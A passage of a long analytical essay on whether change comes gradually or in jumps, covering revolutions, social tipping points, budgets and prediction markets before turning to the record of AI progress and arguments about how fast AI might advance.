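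In Kuran's model, people care about the rewards and punishments for what they say in public, and they also dislike pretending. Suppose supporting the government is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of people who publicly support it, opposing it is worth 10 points multiplied by the share who publicly oppose it, and being fully honest is worth another 6. If nobody openly opposes the government, a person who hates it gets 10 points for supporting it and 6 for opposing it. If 20% of people openly oppose it, both options are worth 8. A country where everybody secretly hated the government could therefore look loyal for decades, then turn against it all at once if open opposition rose from 19% to 21%.

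In reality people differ, so they switch one after another, as in Granovetter's crowd. Kuran gives evidence that even very well-informed people with a great deal to lose have failed to see revolutions coming. In a talk in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin said he expected his generation to die before the revolution came. The Tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that Iran was an island of stability. In December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

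Kuran wrote this before the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, and he applied the theory to them in *Now out of never*. In January 1989 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall might stand for another hundred years. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, about 120,000 a week later, and well over 200,000 the week after that. The Wall opened on 9 November. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

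A revolution tends to look inevitable afterwards, because people stop hiding their grievances and latecomers say they opposed the regime all along. Historians then have plenty of causes to choose from. This is the reverse of the complaint that hindsight can make any change in technology look continuous.

Kuran's theory persuasively explains why these revolutions were surprising, but it does little to help forecasters predict them. Forecasters need to know how much opposition a government faces, but people hide their opposition, so a regime on the edge of collapse can look just like a safe one. Many governments with hidden opponents also survive for a long time. Someone who predicted every January that the East German government would last another year would have been right for almost four decades before being wrong in 1989. Kuran adds that some great changes come gradually, such as those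 caused by long civil wars.

### A tipping point in the laboratory

Researchers can test how the number of dissidents affects a minor social convention, though they can't do the same with a revolution. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. People saw only their own results and their partners' choices, but every group quickly settled on a single name.

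The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each comparing a group with less than 25% confederates to a group with at least 25%. The smaller minorities failed in all five trials, and by the last round an average of 6% of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name. The larger minorities won over a majority in every trial, and those of 25% to 27% persuaded between 72% and 100% of the others.

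The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In a group of 24, that is the difference between five people and six. In one trial, the failed and successful minorities did differ by a single person.

This is good evidence that groups of real people can have tipping points, though ten groups are not many. The 25% figure is much less general. Centola and colleagues don't expect it to apply everywhere, and in their model the critical share depends on how many past encounters people take into account. Participants also cared about the name they were using only because of the money, and people may give up a religion or a language less easily.

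Tipping is sometimes predictable. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, participants' preferences shifted gradually away from an established norm, but it remained costly for anyone to break it alone. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. The experimenters knew the costs and benefits because they had set them, which an intelligence agency studying Iran could not do.

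### Budgets that barely move

Government spending is a better test of everyday politics than revolutions, because every country has a budget every year and researchers don't have to pick out dramatic cases. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), by Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, compares yearly changes in spending across many Western democracies. Most changes are very small, a few are enormous, and the pattern holds in different kinds of political system. In *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending* (2010), Breunig, Koski and Mortensen found a similar mix of small, medium and large changes in Denmark and the United States over many decades.

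Jones and Baumgartner explain this by limited attention. Governments receive far more information than they can act on, so they ignore most problems and repeat last year's decision with a small adjustment. A neglected problem can grow until a scandal or disaster forces everyone to look at it, and politicians then make up for years of inaction all at once. The process resembles the locked fault, and political scientists borrowed the name "punctuated equilibrium" for it.

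The 2009 paper describes the spread of budget changes as a power law. Under a bell curve, very large changes practically never happen. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a change 25 points from the average should occur less than once in a million budgets. Under a power law, each doubling in size makes a change rarer by the same factor. If that factor is four, changes of at least 40% are a sixteenth as common as changes of at least 10%.

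The power law is less certain than the general pattern. Jones later co-wrote a paper warning researchers against reading power laws into budget data, as Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* explains. Researchers usually plot the data on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line, but other distributions with frequent large changes can look nearly straight too. Forecasters can still rely on the finding that small changes are the norm and very large ones are much more common than a bell curve implies.

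### "Nothing ever happens"

Bettors joke that "nothing ever happens," and some figures support them. On Polymarket, a large prediction market where people bet on yes-or-no questions about the future, 73.3% of resolved questions came out No, according to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests an AI forecasting system on 200 questions from Polymarket and three other forecasting platforms in late 2025, and only 12% of them came out Yes. People also seem to expect too much to happen. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that users of two forecasting sites overestimated the chance of a Yes, especially when the outcome was further away.

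However, a No doesn't always mean that nothing changed. If Polymarket asks a separate question about each of ten candidates in an election, nine of the answers will be No even if the result brings drastic change. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket had an average of 2.4 questions per event and 4.1 per political event. One sporting event had 144. Sometimes a Yes means that nothing changed, as when all five of Murphy's questions about whether a swimmer would still hold a world record resolved Yes.

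Questions with a fixed form are more informative. Murphy's set included 20 questions on whether some kind of conflict or unrest, such as battles or protests, would rise above its recent average in a particular country. The answer was Yes for five. Another 20 were about whether it would rise more than tenfold, and the answer was No for all of them. No one developed a vaccine for any of the 20 diseases in the set. These results strongly support continuity, but they cover only a few months.

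If the slogan were a reliable guide that bettors had overlooked, always betting No would make money. In April 2026 the artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin released a bot that does this, with a warning not to expect profits, and it has been losing money. A No bet that pays $1 and wins 73.3% of the time is worth 73.3 cents, so a bettor who pays 75 cents loses on average. To avoid this, the bot pays at most 65 cents. But No is usually that cheap only when other bettors have some reason to expect a Yes, so the 73.3% win rate no longer applies.

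Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used about 561 million purchases to test whether bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes. Contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost an average of 19 cents per dollar if held to the end, while contracts that cost at least 90 cents gained just under 1 cent. Whether this supports the slogan depends on how events are weighted. If each event counts equally, regardless of how many questions or how much money it attracted, the cheap contracts gained about 4%. An unlikely outcome can also be a No, so this isn't purely a test of whether people expect too much change.

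The slogan is less likely to hold as the list of possible events gets longer. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is only 60%. Polymarket sells bets on such bundles. In its 2026 bundle, which included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and an American acquisition of Greenland, bettors put the chance of "nothing" at 56%. Bets on "nothing" lost in two earlier bundles, in one case after American military action.

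Surprises also come in clusters. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Anthony Aguirre of the forecasting site Metaculus wrote, in a message quoted by online forum contributor Dubrawski, that about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions had historically come out Yes, but 54% did from 1 March to early July. A forecaster who relied on the old base rate would have done badly on many questions at once. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker similarly calls continuity a reasonable default for most questions on most days but a poor one for events without precedent.

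This weakness is hard to see in forecasting records. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Take a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year. Someone who correctly says 1% every year can expect a score of 0.0099, and someone who says it's impossible can expect 0.01. It would take centuries to tell them apart by their scores. A bias towards answering No can also make a language model look more accurate than it is. Murphy cites a study of an earlier model whose apparent accuracy came partly from such a bias, which happened to suit the questions.

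### Typical years and total change

A forecaster can be right in almost every year and still be badly wrong about the total. Suppose a budget starts at 100 and, over 20 years, grows by 2% in 19 of them and by 60% in the other. It ends at 233. A forecaster who predicts 2% every year is right 95% of the time but expects the budget to end at 149. The one unusual year accounts for more than half of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

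Earthquake energy is even more concentrated in the largest events. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is roughly a tenth as common. Earthquakes at each magnitude therefore release about three times as much energy in total as those one magnitude lower. Those at the highest magnitude release about twice as much as all the smaller ones combined, so measurements from typical years alone would miss most of the energy.

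We can't assume that technology is like this. In the trends that AI Impacts studied, large, robust jumps accounted for only a small part of the progress. But many of those trends measure a single feature, such as the length of a bridge. Jumps could account for a larger share of the change in political power, where one revolution can end forty years of stability.

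## Has AI itself advanced smoothly so far?

Forecasters can look at AI's own record instead of relying on analogies with ships, steam engines and revolutions. That record is short, and many of its measures are tests designed to suit the models of a particular year, but it concerns the technology they are trying to forecast.

### Chess, photographs and Go

The best chess programs improved fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AI Impacts found no jump in their ratings equal to more than ten years of progress. Yet the best-known event of that period looked sudden. In 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue by 4 points to 2. In 1997 a version that examined about twice as many positions per second beat him by 3½ to 2½. Doubling a computer's speed was ordinary progress at the time, but Kasparov's level happened to lie between those of the two versions.

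AlexNet, the neural network that led most of the field to take up deep learning, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The contest's best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3%. At the earlier pace, a drop that large would have taken a little over four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. This estimate is weak because it relies on only two earlier contests. Other teams then copied AlexNet's approach, and the error rate fell below 4% by 2015.

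AlphaGo is the best candidate for a real jump. In DeepMind's 2016 paper on the program, a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The researchers noted that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. This fits Christiano's view that jumps are most likely where few people have been trying.

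### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Its loss measures its prediction error and is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and at 20% the loss would be 1.6.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls very regularly as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. With model size and data well matched to the computing power, they found roughly that

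loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models too large and giving them too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor and did better for a similar amount of computing. So the curve also depends on the training method, and a better method can shift it.

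AI developers have made successful predictions with scaling laws. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

But the scaling laws relate loss to computing power, not to time. Progress over time has been smooth partly because companies increased their spending fairly steadily. If one company suddenly spent a thousand times as much as anyone before it, its model could be far ahead of the trend over time and still fit the scaling law. The laws also don't predict what a model with a given loss can do.

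### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Suppose a model has to complete ten steps to answer a question, and a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
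| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80%, a researcher who counts only complete answers still sees it fail nearly every time. Between 80% and 99%, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. Counting correct steps instead shows gradual improvement throughout.

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) had drawn attention to patterns like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their accuracy rose sharply. On a broad exam in 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing until they were much larger. Wei and colleagues considered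 whether all-or-nothing scoring was responsible, but they thought it couldn't explain everything, since some of the sudden gains came on multiple-choice tests with no intermediate steps.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers with nearly the right digits, the sudden gains became smooth. With many more test questions, even the smaller models did slightly better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities were found under two scoring methods, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the right option first. The researchers also made "emergent" abilities appear in simple image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

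Later work supports each side in part. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that models did no better than chance on several tests until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used a smooth score, so harsh scoring was not the whole cause. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) had found that during training, models abruptly form circuits that spot and continue repeated patterns, a change visible as a small bump in the loss curve. On the other hand, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning small models on a task can reveal an ability that is about to emerge. This let them predict it in models that used up to four times as much computing power.

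So researchers can often predict an apparent leap if they know which underlying quantity to track, as people could have done with rockets. But the harsh score may be the one that matters to someone using the model, since an engineer who needs the right answer has little use for a solution with nine correct steps out of ten.

### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes perhaps the most widely discussed measure of recent progress. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its expected success rate is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

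METR also calculates the task length at which an agent should succeed 80% of the time, which is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The curve METR fits is symmetrical when time is on a logarithmic scale, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. These are averages, and results vary greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

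Time horizons avoid some of the trouble with all-or-nothing scores. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If it improves to 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent has an even chance of completing, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the time horizon grows exponentially.

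*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, as estimated in January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| As reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

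The second estimate comes from METR (2026). Before METR enlarged its set of tasks, it had put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days. For the third estimate, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

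This looks like a clear change in growth rate without a large jump. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) noted that companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Greenblatt had thought this might raise time horizons to eight hours by then, but it hadn't. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's hadn't produced very large jumps either. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of METR's January figures, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November results don't show a slowdown yet.

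The nearest thing to a jump came in February 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range reaching up to 40 hours. The record then was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, scored about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, the trend implied about seven and a half hours for the new model, so it was roughly three months ahead of the trend. Even that is uncertain, because the confidence interval for its score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

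A jump of three months' progress is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. But the horizon doubles every seven months, so a ten-year jump would have taken it from five hours to about 360 working years.

### How solid is the bend?

Human completion times are a rough scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The leading models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the acceleration in those years may come from the scale. That wouldn't explain rapid growth in 2026, when horizons were already many hours long.

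The longest horizons are also hard to measure, because few tasks are that long and METR often has to estimate how long people would take to do them. Before the new test, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The correction lowered horizons by up to 20%.

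Errors in the estimates of human task times affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several ways of treating the uncertainty in human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't show whether it did.

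### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Newer versions of Astra and Fable have since taken the top two places.

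Growth in this index also sped up, but earlier. In late 2025 Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until spring 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, which matches the faster trend almost exactly. Public models therefore show no further acceleration on this measure, while METR's horizons were growing faster over the same period.

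However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates, partly from a version of the index for Anthropic's models, that progress inside the company has roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, and no change in the rate of progress. That argument is hard to maintain once unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits well. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether progress jumped and then sped up or only sped up.

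The scale is also a problem, because going from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as going from 130 to 140, just as ten points of IQ may not mean the same thing at every level. A different but equally sensible scale could make the bend sharper or remove it. Time horizons at least have a natural unit, but Fithian's results suggest that equal increases in time don't always represent equal improvements either.

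### Work that a computer can't mark

Both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. METR's new test includes some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, where the best recent models reach "borderline above the bar" and those of a year ago were clearly below it. But two rough grades can't show whether the improvement was smooth.

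In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the usual trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. If the gap were constant, it would only mean that everyday work is harder, and AI would still be improving at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap has widened since June, because OpenAI's internal figure has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the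 recent acceleration applies mainly to tasks that are easy to check.

### The Olympiad forecasts

After their debate in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a prediction to disagree about, which was that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Yudkowsky gave the prediction at least a 16% chance. Christiano gave it less than 8%, and gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

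In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. Both models worked within the time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. They solved five of the six problems and failed the hardest one.

Christiano had said that if he lost, he would see it as a strong sign that the pace of takeoff depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on the gradual scaling of machine learning. He thought he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Bayes' rule gives a similar increase. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, which raises a 30% chance to 46%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved the other way by only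 about 10%.

The gold medal came earlier than Christiano expected, but that alone doesn't make it a jump. A year before, two DeepMind systems had together scored 28 points, one short of gold. The 2025 models were a large improvement, since the earlier systems had needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and had taken up to three days on some of them. Still, anyone who followed the 2024 contest had a year's notice, though people who used only public models had less. When the research project MathArena tested public models on the 2025 problems, the best scored about 13 points, too few even for bronze, and the announcements of gold came within days. The outcome of the forecast is therefore modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and better evidence of how quickly companies can improve an ability once they concentrate on it.

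### A jump in mathematics?

A little over a year after the Olympiad, AI began to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November researchers using AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

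A count of famous problems solved by AI would show a dramatic leap that autumn, but it would give no credit for nine-tenths of a proof. Famous problems are also famous because the best people failed to solve them, so many are probably only slightly too hard for humans. Suppose AI's mathematical ability rises at a steady one point a year, and the difficulties of 100 famous problems follow a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of half a point. When AI reaches 9 points, it can solve about two of them, and 18 months later it can solve 84.

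Measures that don't have this problem look less abrupt. When Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% at its release in September 2026, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and models released in between had many intermediate scores. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics alone and 166 on its overall index. If the two scales are comparable, that 4-point difference is only about three months of progress at 15 points a year. By early 2026, AI systems had also begun solving some of the easier open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

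The Navier–Stokes work fits Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version comes first. OpenAI's result needed an outside force. Ten weeks later, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the more striking case without one, which Terence Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute who deserves credit for the earlier result, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were clearly already working on the problem, so no single project was years ahead of everyone else.

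OpenAI also had about 10,000 AI agents work on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). Part of the apparent leap in ability may therefore come from an increase in the effort devoted to one problem.

One mathematical record does allow a test like AI Impacts'. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The record was 21 in 1994, 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. At the average rate from 1994 to 2024, a gain of three would take about 11 years. It took two, so it came about nine years early. At the average rate from 2006 to 2024,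 it came about 52 years early. Mathematicians who worked on this narrow question saw something close to a discontinuity, although the searches used a technique from 2006.

This evidence fits a fast but fairly steady trend crossing a threshold better than it fits a jump in mathematical ability. It can't rule out a modest jump, because nobody has a reliable scale for the difficulty of open problems. Even if the trend was steady, the result would still feel sudden to a mathematician who had spent ten years on one of those problems.

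### Forecasters and bots

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It scores each team by the logarithm of the probability that team gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means giving the true outcome about 22% more probability on average, such as 73% instead of 60%.

Professional forecasters led AI systems by about 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, 9 in the fourth, 18 in early 2025 and 20 in spring 2025. By spring 2026 the gap had almost disappeared, though anyone extrapolating the earlier figures would have expected the professionals to stay ahead for years. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In September, AI systems took the first two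 places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

The gap's earlier widening may have been partly chance, since each comparison covered only about a hundred questions and the questions changed every time. Better language models might also have been closing the gap before the scores showed it. But the contest's earlier scores gave almost no warning of the tie, even though the models behind the bots were improving steadily on other tests. As with Deep Blue, the leaders of the Cup changed when AI passed the best people, which required no jump in its ability. The tie may not last long, unless both teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

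## Could AI be an exception to the pattern?

A forecaster can accept the whole historical record and still expect AI to leap ahead, because AI can do research and earlier technologies such as ships, engines and drugs could not. People who expect a leap point to the evolution of humans, the chance that AI lacks only one important idea, and above all the possibility that AI will improve itself. Self-improvement has become much easier to study this year because leading AI companies have started publishing figures on how much their models speed up the companies' own work.

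### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky concludes from human evolution that a modest change in how a mind is built can vastly change what it can do, and he expects something similar to happen with AI. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is now about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most and use twigs to catch termites, while humans number more than eight billion and have walked on the Moon.

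One version of the argument is that if humans differ from other apes mainly in having bigger brains, AI might improve disproportionately when developers give it more hardware. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level, because they would hardly leave such a cheap improvement until the end.

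Greenblatt thinks a leap of this kind is possible but unlikely. He roughly estimates that ten times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human ability. At that rate, an AI that matches the average professional in some field would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to match the best people, if they are four standard deviations better. But making a human brain ten times as large might add about four standard deviations of IQ. If AI started to improve at that rate, a tenfold increase would be enough. Even then, Greenblatt expects AI to take months, or maybe weeks, to pass through the human range.

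In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was not optimising for usefulness. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred in the forest. It did little to favour skill at making technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so easy improvements in those skills remained available. The skills improved quickly once they began to help our ancestors have more children. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so we should expect them to make the easy improvements as they find them.

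If a horse breeder selects only for colour for a century and then switches to speed, the horses will suddenly start getting faster. This wouldn't happen if the breeder had selected for speed all along.

AI Impacts points out that if Christiano is right, someone trying to produce humanlike success could probably have made a somewhat worse version of a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The group also doubts that humans succeeded mainly because individuals were so much cleverer. Language, which lets groups share their inventions, may matter more. The timing supports this, since people with brains about the size of ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for more than 90% of that time there were probably never more than a few million of them.

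Yudkowsky answers that natural selection never favoured space travel among our ancestors either. It favoured things like making better stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the ability to do physics came as a by-product. A company that trains AI to write software could get a more general ability in the same way. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he added that the benefits of improving the brain can't have shrunk steeply, since natural selection kept enlarging it for millions of years even though brains use a lot of energy.

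The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He argued that Christiano's reply works only if developers know what to optimise for, and that they may overlook something important, as natural selection did. For instance, developers who test each AI on its own might neglect its ability to build on other AIs' work, then improve that ability very quickly once they noticed the gap.

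Something a little like this has already happened. For years developers trained language models mainly to predict text, and only later trained them heavily to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Ngo was right that developers can neglect a valuable ability, but in this case the result was faster progress rather than a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human.

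### One missing insight

If a technology is simple, people might discover it in a few steps or even one, and if it is also very valuable, each step could be a huge advance. Some people think intelligence is like this. AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things before, yet jumps in progress have been rare. To expect a jump in AI, we would need reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

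The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a more detailed version of the argument in 2025. He doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and expects it to come from a different, fairly simple learning algorithm similar to the one the human brain uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a small team with modest hardware might be able to build such a system. He thinks that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligent one might take anywhere from zero to 30 person-years of work.

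Byrnes also answers the argument that somebody will build a slightly worse version first. He agrees that somebody would, but thinks language models would outperform it at everything people pay for, so few would notice or invest in it. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance expect language models to improve smoothly all the way to superintelligence, which would leave them watching the wrong kind of AI.

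Greenblatt replied that he saw about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He thought a milder surprise was more likely, in which a new method would cause a jump worth at least two years of AI progress. He put the chance of this at about 10% before AI could fully automate AI research, and 20% before AI was far beyond human ability.

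His confidence in gradual progress didn't depend much on language models. He gave only about a 65% chance that they would be the key technology if AGI arrived before 2035. But he expected any new method to need a lot of computing power at first, and to work badly before it worked well. He also treated the huge investment in AI as about two-to-one evidence against Byrnes's view, because gradualists had predicted it and Byrnes's view implied nothing either way. That would lower a 50% belief in Byrnes's view to 33%, but a 90% belief only to 82%.

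In the same discussion, another participant expected new methods to improve gradually but to become useful abruptly. Suppose a firm pays a person $50 to do a task, or $20 to check an AI's attempt. If the AI is right 60% of the time and a person redoes the failures, the average cost is $40. At 98%, it is $21. If the AI then improves enough for the firm to stop checking, the cost falls to almost nothing. That last small improvement saves more than the whole rise from 60% to 98%.

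Byrnes's argument is hard to test because it makes few predictions about what happens before the crucial system appears, so progress in language models is only weak evidence against it. But as Greenblatt noted, these models could make his scenario more likely if they do more of the research and help someone find the new method. The chance that someone finds a missing insight therefore depends partly on how much AI can speed up AI research.

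### Just below and just above criticality

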